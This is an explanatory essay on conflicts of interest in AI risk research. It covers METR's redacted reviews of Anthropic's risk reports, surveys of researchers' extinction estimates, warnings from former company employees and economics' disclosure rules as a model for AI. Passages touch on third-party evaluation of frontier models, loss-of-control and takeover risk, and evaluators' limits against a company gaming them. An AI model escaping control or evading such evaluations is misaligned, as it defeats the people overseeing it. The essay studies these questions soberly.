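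Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

### Criticism from an evaluator that needs access

METR also criticised Anthropic's own account of the risk. In August 2026 the company had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have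 been more informative.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further, concluding from METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

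METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic report in May 2026. That report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but METR (2026) found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. The company had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

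So an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticise it in public. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access after the review in May. But both times METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody yet knows whether METR would keep its access if it found that Anthropic should stop using a valuable model. METR also acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would not work against a company that was trying to game them.

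### The case for company control

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private, and security is perhaps the strongest. An outside evaluator that holds secrets about unreleased models is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026, and that attackers probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. To limit leaks, METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code name.

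Privacy is also a strong reason to restrict access, especially to records of what people write to a chatbot. Social media companies restricted researchers' access to data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. But a company can apply privacy rules selectively. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Facebook cited privacy when it limited researchers' data, but gave private companies less restricted data for free.

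Some findings could help people misuse AI. A paper that explains exactly how testers got a model to assist with a cyberattack may be more useful to criminals than to other researchers. Computer security researchers have long handled this problem by reporting a flaw to the software's maker first and publishing after the maker has had time to fix it. That works less well if the flaw has no fix, and then there is a real case for never publishing the method.

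Trade secrets are the hardest reason to assess, because they protect profits and perhaps safety. If racing to build more capable AI is dangerous, as many AI safety researchers believe, then publishing a technique that speeds up every company could do harm. But this argument is also very convenient for the company that owns the technique. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, gives reasons to publish evidence about risk. Cotra argues that competitors mainly learn about each other's safety practices from what they publish, since sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Publishing the evidence also lets outside scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

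All four reasons can justify withholding details such as a training method, a user's messages or the wording of an attack, but they rarely justify hiding the existence of a study or the direction of its results. They also can't explain a choice between two equally revealing statements. Telling the public in August that AI had sped up research by a factor of "roughly two" would have helped rivals no more than saying "not yet by a factor of 2".

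## Whether ties lead experts to overstate or understate AI risk

Experts with ties to AI companies are accused of both understating and overstating risk. The companies control much of what outsiders can learn about their models, yet some of the most alarming statements about AI come from the companies' own executives and staff. In finance before 2008, by contrast, critics suspected economists with ties to banks of playing risks down, and hardly anyone thought bank directors were exaggerating the danger of derivatives.

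### What each accusation predicts

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes three motives that cynics attribute to companies that warn about their own AI products. One is advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Another is distracting people from harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which fear of AI leads to rules that only a few large companies can satisfy.

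Other critics make similar complaints without alleging a plot. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the view that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Such speculation would be industrial distraction only if a company paid for it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is concentrating the industry and making it less transparent. This could be true even if everyone who warned about superintelligence was sincere.

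The opposite accusation is that experts with a stake in AI play the danger down, or admit it but prefer remedies that let their company keep building. Each accusation predicts something different:

| Accusation | Prediction about people with company ties |
|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | They give higher estimates of the danger than outsiders do, and higher ones in public than in private |
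| Warnings distract from present harms | They talk about extinction and neglect harms such as discrimination |
| Warnings invite rules that shut out rivals | They favour rules that cost small companies more than their own |
| Ties make experts play the danger down | They give lower estimates than outsiders do, and lower ones in public than in private |
| Ties make experts prefer technical fixes | They give estimates similar to outsiders' but are less willing to slow down or stop |

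### How worried outside researchers are

Alexander thinks all three alleged plots are clearly false. He first argues that experts without company ties are just as worried as those with them. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority.

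These totals show that many academics are worried, but they do not compare people with and without ties. The 2023 edition of the survey comes closer, because it gives separate results for academia and industry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers. The median respondents in academia and in industry both gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

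That is evidence against a large bias in either direction, but the comparison is crude. Industry includes many companies that do not build the most advanced models and have never warned about extinction. People also often answer such questions with round numbers, so two groups can have the same median even if their views differ. Some of the academics had probably received money from companies too, since Abdalla and Abdalla found that most of the computer science professors they examined had.

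The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three ways, and each respondent saw only one of them:

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

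Respondents asked about losing control of AI gave higher estimates than those asked about catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. The loss-of-control wording was also the only one for which more than half of respondents (51%) gave at least 10%. Alexander does not say which wording his figure of more than half comes from. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people saw the odds of other unlikely events.

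Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. They report in the journal version of the paper that most groups responded at similar rates.

A sceptic might still prefer someone else to run the survey, because the paper's acknowledgements thank the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, as well as Joe Carlsmith and Daniel Kokotajlo, who have both written about catastrophic risks from AI. But the respondents were not all alarmists, since about 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

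Alexander also points to the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, became prominent in warning about the danger in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned that year. Bengio has a smaller and different stake, because his non-profit receives grants for AI safety research. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. LeCun therefore has the largest commercial stake and is the least alarmed, but he was a sceptic long before he started the company.

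Such disagreements may also have causes other than money. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk gave a higher estimate of 9%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Studying the subject may convince people that the danger is real, or people who already fear AI may be more likely to study it.

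### Views that came before the companies

Alexander also argues that the leaders who now warn about AI did so before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a long discussion of the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he focused mainly on safety and hoped that competing organisations could cooperate on it.

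That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body to avoid a dangerous arms race. In a *New Yorker* passage that Alexander quotes, Hedley says OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers this correctly, at least one senior executive saw no commercial advantage in talking about the danger.

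Amodei's fears about AI predate his stake in Anthropic, so he did not invent them to sell Claude. But the stake could still affect how often he mentions the danger, how soon he expects it and what he thinks Anthropic should do about it. Investors may also have helped to select him. If they prefer founders who believe AI will be immensely powerful, many successful founders will sincerely believe that it could also be immensely dangerous.

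### Whether the warnings pay

Alexander also argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells customers its product might kill them could frighten them away, and one that asks for regulation cannot control which rules it gets. Many employees would also have to keep up the pretence, and former employees with no reason to protect the company have not exposed any such plot.

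This is a good argument against a deliberate plot, but a warning can help a company even if nobody intended it to. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar suggests that companies may fund research on extinction because it makes their technology look "world-historically powerful". Kumar is enthusiastic about AI, so he has no obvious reason to think badly of the companies. An executive can sincerely fear AI, believe that the company should build it anyway, and benefit from the attention.

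The accusation about shutting out rivals is easier to check, because companies publish the rules they want. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down, warning that within six to twelve months AI models could be capable of taking over the entire internet. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that he wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Such limits would restrict the leading companies first, so they are a poor way to shut out smaller ones. They could still help Anthropic if they kept the companies in their current order.

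Fear of extinction does not appear to have made researchers forget about other harms. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. However, the survey covered researchers, and politicians and journalists have less time for several problems at once.

### People who left and gave up money

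People who give up money to warn about AI are hard to accuse of exaggerating its risks for profit. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement in 2024, and he could not have known that the company would later back down. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo now thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Alexander is not a neutral judge of this testimony, since he and Kokotajlo both helped write a well-known 2025 forecast about AI.

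Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and not on safety. According to Alexander, he probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. In posts explaining his decision, quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language in the press but express fear in private.

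If Coxon is right, the companies' public statements understate what their leaders believe, whereas the advertising theory predicts that they overstate it. His claim is one person's account of private conversations, though others soon supported his warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a charity for alignment research. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

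Some people who still work at AI companies are almost as blunt. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Company ties do not silence everyone, but they may still affect how strongly people speak or how many stay quiet.

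Testimony from former employees can seriously overstate how worried a company's staff are about AI risk, because the most worried employees have the most reason to resign and speak out. Those who leave because they think the fears are silly have little reason to talk to a journalist. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are very worried, and that 30 of them resign and say so in public. Of the other 900, only nine leave and talk publicly about AI risk. Then 77% of the former employees in the news are very worried, compared with 10% of the original staff.

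*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk with the researchers in the 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the risk was about 50%, while the researchers' was 5%. The questions and dates differed somewhat, but part of the gap probably arose through self-selection, with worried people more likely to attend.

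Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. People who leave AI companies may also acquire new conflicts of interest. Kokotajlo, for example, started a non-profit that warns about AI, and such non-profits often depend on donors who fear AI.

### The size of the risk and the choice of remedy

Researchers who agree about the danger may still disagree about what to do. In the 2023 survey, 35% of researchers thought slower AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, while 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions,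 so their figures do not measure the size of any shift.

A financial stake may influence what experts recommend doing about AI risk more than it influences their estimates of that risk. An employee loses little money by saying that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, but could lose a lot if the company stopped work on its next model. The employee can therefore believe the warning and still look for a reason to keep building.

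In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun human control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress, but they did not ask their employers to stop. They explained that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure is real, and an industry-wide slowdown could still cost the signers money, but they lose no money from their request until governments act.

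Outsiders can reach the same conclusion. In *Against SURA* (October 2026), Alexander argued against the view that worried employees must resign and that safety-minded companies must stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that care most about safety to be in the lead, so they can pause together for as long as their lead lasts and use the time for alignment research. If they stopped earlier, he fears, less careful companies would overtake them. Alexander does not work for an AI company, so pay from one cannot explain his view.

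Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this plan is in practice the same as a nationalist race to build AI first. In his view, both involve people who consider themselves the good side going as fast as they can because they fear someone worse. He describes his confidence as only medium. He thinks AI intellectuals in the San Francisco area have moved from building large coalitions to building small ones. If so, loyalty to a group may affect what experts say about AI risk as much as money does.

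Legum judges Amodei by his proposed remedies, calling them "relatively toothless". He also saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down, and that has held up well, since METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. His view of the remedies is a little harsh. He thought it unclear what employee-like access for evaluators would mean in practice, but within weeks METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices.

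### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

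Anthropic holds that the whole industry should slow down together. Amodei has called for shared limits and government regulation, and the statement Kaplan signed in July cites competition, the company's main reason for not stopping alone. The critics reply that a company that believes its own warnings should not be racing at all. Alexander and Buterin have much the same disagreement.

The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. People who think the warnings are exaggerated and people who think the danger is greater than Anthropic admits can both sign because Anthropic does not act as if it believes the warnings. The number of signatures is therefore not evidence of whether ties lead experts to overstate or understate the risk.

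Anthropic's critics have ties too. When Elon Musk's AI company xAI started in 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. Readers should know that he has advised one of Anthropic's competitors, but they can easily check the main charges without trusting him. Anthropic has dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and it builds the kind of AI it warns about.

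### Academic incentives to criticise AI

University researchers may have their own reasons to exaggerate. Kumar argues that journals are more likely to publish articles that criticise AI, and that applicants win grants by identifying ethical problems that need more research. He was replying to an open letter that asked philosophy journals to require disclosure of industry ties. He supports disclosure, but he thinks industry money is a minor problem in philosophy because the great majority of work on AI ethics is critical of AI.

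Academics also have personal reasons to dislike AI. Kumar mentions students who hand in chatbot-written essays, journals flooded with poor AI-written papers, and the prospect that cheap expertise will lower professors' status. He cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who likened asking academics about AI to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Kumar discloses that he has taken no money from AI companies and that the John Templeton Foundation helped fund the essay.

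Craig Callender, one of the letter's two organisers, replied in the comments on O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* that a small amount of biased work can have a large effect on policy, even if most of the literature is critical. Public and non-profit funders paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, yet the tobacco industry protected its products for decades. A few scientists likewise had a large influence on climate change denial, and industry-funded reports have appeared in congressional hearings and the media.

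Kumar answered that he had been responding to the fear that industry would flood the field with favourable research. His main point was that professional and social incentives distort philosophy more than industry money does, and in the opposite direction.

Kumar and Callender could both be right, because Kumar describes the average paper and Callender describes the papers that politicians use. A legislator who wants to avoid regulation needs only one respectable study, however many others disagree with it. But Callender's examples do not show that industry-funded philosophers have had this kind of influence, and Kumar does not measure how much academic incentives change what philosophers conclude.

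Kumar considers it a conflict of interest when someone's career depends on finding problems with AI. Bero and Grundy would class this as ordinary ambition, though their reasoning is less convincing if journals strongly prefer one side. But the incentives Kumar describes mostly favour work on subjects such as bias, surveillance and unemployment, so they do not explain why computer science academics worry about extinction.

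### Following the same people over time

The most useful test would compare the same people's views before and after they join an AI company. If ties lead people to exaggerate their warnings, their estimates of the danger should rise. If ties make them complacent, their estimates should fall, or they should become less willing to support a slowdown.

Carlsmith originally put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and by 2022 he had raised this to more than 10%. When he joined Anthropic in November 2025, he still gave the danger a double-digit probability. He is only one person and had barely started the job, but he dates his views, which makes later comparisons easier. For example, Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, says he wrote the essay behind the talk before joining the company.

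A larger study would also need people who did not change jobs, because opinions about AI change quickly even among people who stay where they are. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Suppose that people who join AI companies lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to 15%, while similar people who stay at universities raise theirs from 20% to 25%. Joining a company would then be associated with an estimate ten percentage points lower than staying, twice the drop in the joiners' own estimates.

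*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, could provide such data if enough of its members changed employers. Its organisers would need to ask about remedies as well as risks, and to keep surveying people who leave a company quietly. Comparing anonymous answers from company staff with their companies' public statements would also test Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears.

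Surveying Anthropic's employees before and after their February 2026 share sale could also have shown whether they became more willing to support a pause once they owned fewer shares. The employees most worried about AI risk might have been the keenest to sell, so researchers would have needed to record each person's views before the company announced the sale.

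## What disclosure rules changed in economics, and the call for them in AI research

Comparing researchers' views before and after they acquire a tie requires a record of that tie. Economists began recording ties systematically in their leading journals after the financial crisis. AI research has fewer disclosure rules, so AI researchers can learn from what the economists' rules achieved and where they fell short.

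### The open letter and the 2012 rules

The American Economic Association had discussed professional ethics on and off since the 1940s. Bruegel's *Ethical economists* (2012) credits *Inside Job* and the attacks on the profession around that time with making the association act. Epstein and Carrick-Hagenbarth organised an open letter urging the association to "adopt a code of ethics that requires disclosure of potential conflicts of interest". Central Banking's *US economists push for ethical code* reports that the letter had 297 signatures by the association's annual meeting in January 2011. The signers included George Akerlof, a Nobel laureate, and Christina Romer, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers.

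Glenn Hubbard and Frederic Mishkin, two of the economists Ferguson had criticised in the film, also wanted clearer standards. The Bend Bulletin's *Academic economists consider ethics code* (2010) reported that Hubbard thought the association's plan to consider the matter sounded "like a very good idea" and that Mishkin strongly supported it. Few people objected to disclosure in principle, but there was more disagreement about who should enforce it, which was why Larry Summers had refused to sign.

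In early 2011 the American Economic Association appointed a panel of five, chaired by the Nobel laureate Robert Solow. The association announced new rules for its journals on 5 January 2012 (American Economic Association 2012), and they took effect that July, according to the UCLA Faculty Association's *Full Disclosure at AEA Begins Tomorrow*.

The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* requires authors to state who paid for the research and to name every interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in the past three years, for example in consulting fees or grants. An interested party is any person or organisation with a financial, ideological or political stake in the subject. In-kind support, such as access to data, also counts. Authors must list any paid or unpaid post as an officer or director of a relevant organisation, and must report the same ties for close relatives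 and partners. They must also disclose whether anyone had a right to review the paper before its release.

An author with nothing to disclose must say so. An author who has signed a non-disclosure agreement must reveal that it exists and give as much information as it allows. Referees can read these statements while reviewing the paper, and anyone can read them after publication.

### Ties that the rules miss

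The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Examples* explain how the rules apply to particular cases. The table lists some of these cases, each with a rough equivalent from AI safety research.

| Tie | Must the author disclose it? | Equivalent in AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Company data that the author obtained as a consultant four years ago and uses in the paper | Yes | Free use of an unreleased model |
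| The data's owner may review the paper, even if only to protect confidential details | Yes | An AI company may redact an evaluator's report |
| Money for a different project from a foundation with a position on the subject | Yes | A grant from a donor who campaigns against advanced AI |
| A job or consultancy that ended more than three years ago | Encouraged | A former job at an AI company |
| Shares worth over $10,000, held directly, in companies the paper concerns | Encouraged | Shares kept after leaving an AI company |
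| The same shares, held through a diversified fund | No | A pension fund that owns some Google shares |
| Religious or other personal beliefs | No | A belief that AI is dangerous, or that it is not |

The economists' rules are lenient about shares, which would be a serious gap in AI research. A professor who earned $10,000 from an AI company last year would have to disclose it, while someone who left the company four years ago with shares worth millions would only be encouraged to disclose them. A version of the rules for AI research would need to require researchers to disclose shares.

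Authors must name the companies that paid them but don't have to say how much. The survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests that readers would like to know the amount, because their trust in an expert witness's study fell further when they learned that the fee was $400,000.

A paper on Uber in the association's *American Economic Review* shows how little a disclosure can reveal. In a statement quoted by Conlow, co-author Alan Krueger said he had co-written a paper commissioned by Uber but had no ongoing relationship with the company. In another paper, Krueger disclosed that he had consulted for Uber in December 2014 and January 2015. The first statement did not mention the consulting or what Uber had paid.

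The biggest gap is outside the journals. The association only "urges" economists to follow its principles in newspaper articles, broadcasts and testimony to lawmakers. Undisclosed ties in those places did the most to cause the scandal, and audiences there are least able to judge the work. The association can't easily control what its members say on television, but it could at least make disclosure there a condition of publishing in its journals.

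Competition lawyers have tried to fill this gap with guidance. In an interview with Shi, the managing editor of ProMarket, two members of the Academic Society for Competition Law described the first update to its disclosure policy since 2018. The policy requires members to disclose ties in all communication about their research, and the new guidelines explain how to do this in interviews and on social media. The society also encourages members to ask conference organisers for a round of disclosures before presentations begin. It doesn't bar people with ties from speaking or publishing.

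### The 2018 code of conduct

The open letter had asked for a code of ethics, but the association did not adopt one until April 2018. In *Interim Report*, Campbell, Bertrand and colleagues (2018) were chiefly concerned with harassment, discrimination and a culture hostile to women, not conflicts of interest, though the committee had also heard of economists who failed to disclose relevant financial interests. The committee preferred a short statement of principles to detailed rules, partly because the association's journals already had detailed policies.

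More than 200 members commented on the American Economic Association's draft code of professional conduct. Hartmann, Reich and Appelbaum (2018), in *Leading Economists Comment on the AEA's Draft Code of Professional Conduct*, called it "seriously incomplete". Campbell, Bertrand and colleagues (2018), in *Final Report*, then added that professional integrity requires disclosing real and perceived conflicts of interest. They also recommended a standing committee to check periodically whether the code was serving its purpose.

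The American Economic Association's *AEA Code of Professional Conduct* (2018) covers conflicts of interest in half a sentence. It does not define them, specify where economists should disclose them or set any penalty. It states only a principle, but that principle applies to all of an economist's professional work, including the op-eds and testimony that the journal rules leave out.

Conlow argues that economics, unlike law and medicine, has no code of ethics and no enforced disclosure requirements. The first claim is not literally true, since the 2018 code mentions conflicts of interest, but she is right that the code has little force. A lawyer or doctor who breaks professional rules can lose the licence to practise, while nobody needs a licence to be an economist or to advise a government on economics. Conlow therefore proposes stronger government requirements and a code that the profession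 enforces. AI safety researchers don't need a licence either, so a code of conduct for them would have the same weakness unless employers, funders or governments backed it.

### What the rules achieved

Ten of the 19 economists in Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein's study had posted disclosure statements on their web pages by early 2011, a year before the association's new rules. They probably did so more out of embarrassment than because of regulation. But embarrassment mostly affected people whom critics were already watching, and a statement on a web page helps only readers who think to look for it.

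The journal rules then made many more ties visible. Barrios and colleagues used authors' statements to count conflicted articles in the *American Economic Review* (59%, or 65% under a broader definition, and later 39%), which nobody could have done for the years before the crisis.

In the later version of their study, the most common conflict, found in 21% of articles, was the use of data that the owner could refuse to share. In 16%, an author worked for an organisation with a stake in the results, and only about 4% had a research grant from an interested party. Using data from public bodies such as the Census Bureau also counted as a conflict, so many of these ties are far less worrying than a seat on a bank's board.

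Barrios and colleagues found most of the information about data access in the files that authors supply so that others can repeat their analysis. Most authors had left it out of their disclosure statements. The team also found conflicts of interest in 29% of articles in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, which does not consider such conflicts when it decides what to publish. They had only the first footnote of each article to go on, so the journal's lower figure may reflect less disclosure rather than fewer ties.

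Economists rate their own disclosures of conflicts of interest more highly than those of their colleagues. When Barrios and colleagues asked whether academic economists generally disclose their conflicts adequately, 2% answered "yes", 43% "mostly", 26% "sometimes", 13% "occasionally" and 5% "no", while 10% did not know. Asked about their own past disclosures, 78% answered "yes" and 17% "mostly". Both sets of answers can be right only if people who disclose badly were much less likely to take part, which is possible given the low response rates. It is more likely that economists judge themselves more kindly than they judge their colleagues, much as people in Babcock and colleagues' experiments saw bias only in their opponents.

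Barrios and colleagues suspect that weak enforcement explains the distrust. If an author hides a conflict of interest, the association's journals can withdraw their acceptance of a paper or attach a public note to a published one, and its Executive Committee can decide on further action. But the team writes that punishments are rare and get little publicity. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that some authors had deliberately withheld their conflicts to keep their influence with policymakers. Authors have a reason to stay silent, because disclosing a conflict reduces their credibility while hiding it carries only a small risk of a public note.

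### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also backfire when everyone complies. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, but received advice from another volunteer who had examined it more closely. Guessers earned more for accuracy. Some advisers were also paid for the accuracy of the guess, while others earned more the higher it was. Only some of the guessers with conflicted advisers learned how their adviser was paid. The approximate averages were:

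| How the adviser was paid | Adviser's suggestion | Volunteer's guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| For a high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

The guessers who knew of the conflict guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with $3 for those who did not know. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which more than offset the extra caution, so disclosure left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off.

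Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. The guessers knew that the advice was too high but not by how much, and people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it.

The volunteers in this game gave anonymous advice and had no reputation to protect, whereas a researcher who exaggerates in a paper may face referees, rival studies and years of embarrassment. The game is a better model of an expert's remarks to a journalist or a minister, who can't check them and may never hear from the expert again, than of a scientific paper.

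The advisers also had no way to avoid their conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that when advisers could decline a conflict of interest, the prospect of disclosure led more of them to do so, and their advice was then less biased. A professor can decline a consulting contract, but a full-time employee of an AI company can avoid the conflict only by resigning, so disclosure is less likely to improve the advice of company staff.

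Expert readers seem to do better than the guessers. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that medical journal articles with disclosed industry ties were cited more than others, perhaps because companies work with prominent researchers. But the advantage was smaller for review articles, which leave more room for bias. This suggests that doctors and scientists pay attention to where a conflict matters most. It doesn't show that they discount the articles by the right amount, and it is weak evidence about lay readers, who can't tell which parts of a paper a sponsor could have influenced.

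### The philosophers' open letter

Many philosophers now write about AI, and some work with the companies that build it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science, told the journal *Science* that there had been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). In July 2026 she and Craig Callender were gathering signatures for an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure. The letter had about 170 signatures when they explained their reasons on the blog Daily Nous.

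The letter calls for all philosophy journals to require authors to disclose any conflict of interest that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. Its list, quoted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications*, covers financial ties through jobs, consultancies, grants and investments. The non-financial ties include past affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. This list suits AI better than the economists' rules because it explicitly covers investments and free access to models.

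O'Connor and Callender say philosophy lacks such rules because it used to receive little private money. When foundations began to fund more of it, the discipline still did not develop medicine's habits. O'Connor and Callender regard disclosure as an easy first step.

Patrick Lin, who signed the letter and has industry ties, raised most of the practical objections in the comments. He asked whether a paid trip to an AI conference would count, and said he could not possibly work out who had sponsored all his trips over 20 years. O'Connor answered that typical disclosure policies cover travel gifts. Lin replied that the policies of *Science* and *Nature*, which the letter uses as models, do not mention travel. Callender pointed out that drug companies used to pay for doctors' holidays in the Bahamas and call them conferences, but he agreed that the boundary was hard to draw.

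The economists' rules already solve much of this problem. Three years is short enough to remember, and the $10,000 threshold exempts an ordinary conference trip but covers a long series of trips paid for by one company. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their colleagues have also shown that a stricter standard is workable. The one-paragraph declaration in their 2026 study of social media research listed two conferences at which Google or Meta had paid for accommodation, a paid talk at Amazon, and Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong.

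Another commenter suggested a register of interests for ties that become relevant only later. Suppose a philosopher visited snail farms at the industry's expense and years later began writing about taxation with the industry's money. The philosopher could add the old trips to the register without correcting old papers. The commenter knew of no discipline that did this, but some economists do something similar. Zingales, for example, keeps a full disclosure statement on his university's website and links to it from his papers.

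Personal relationships are harder to handle, because a public list of them would expose people who never agreed to appear in it. They matter in AI safety research, where many people on both sides of an evaluation are friends, housemates or spouses. One reader of the blog proposed that authors tell the journal about such ties and that others see them only on request. An editor could then choose suitable referees while keeping the relationships private. The same reader asked what researchers bound by non-disclosure agreements should do, and got no answer. The economists' rule of stating that an agreement exists would work here too.

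Lin also argued that if the aim is to expose motivated reasoning, authors might as well declare their religion and politics. *Science* does ask authors to declare personal beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. O'Connor replied that industry is different because companies often get involved in research to protect a dangerous product, and Lin answered that one could say the same of some churches and political parties. Bero and Grundy's test of whether a person could get rid of the interest gives a better reason to treat industry ties and personal beliefs differently.

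Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosing it but worried about what might follow the "first step". Callender said he and O'Connor were asking for transparency, not for journals to reject work with industry ties. Victor Kumar doubted that disclosure would be effective, which made him more worried about further steps. The results in economics partly support his doubt, since better disclosure rules there did not persuade economists that their colleagues were being open.

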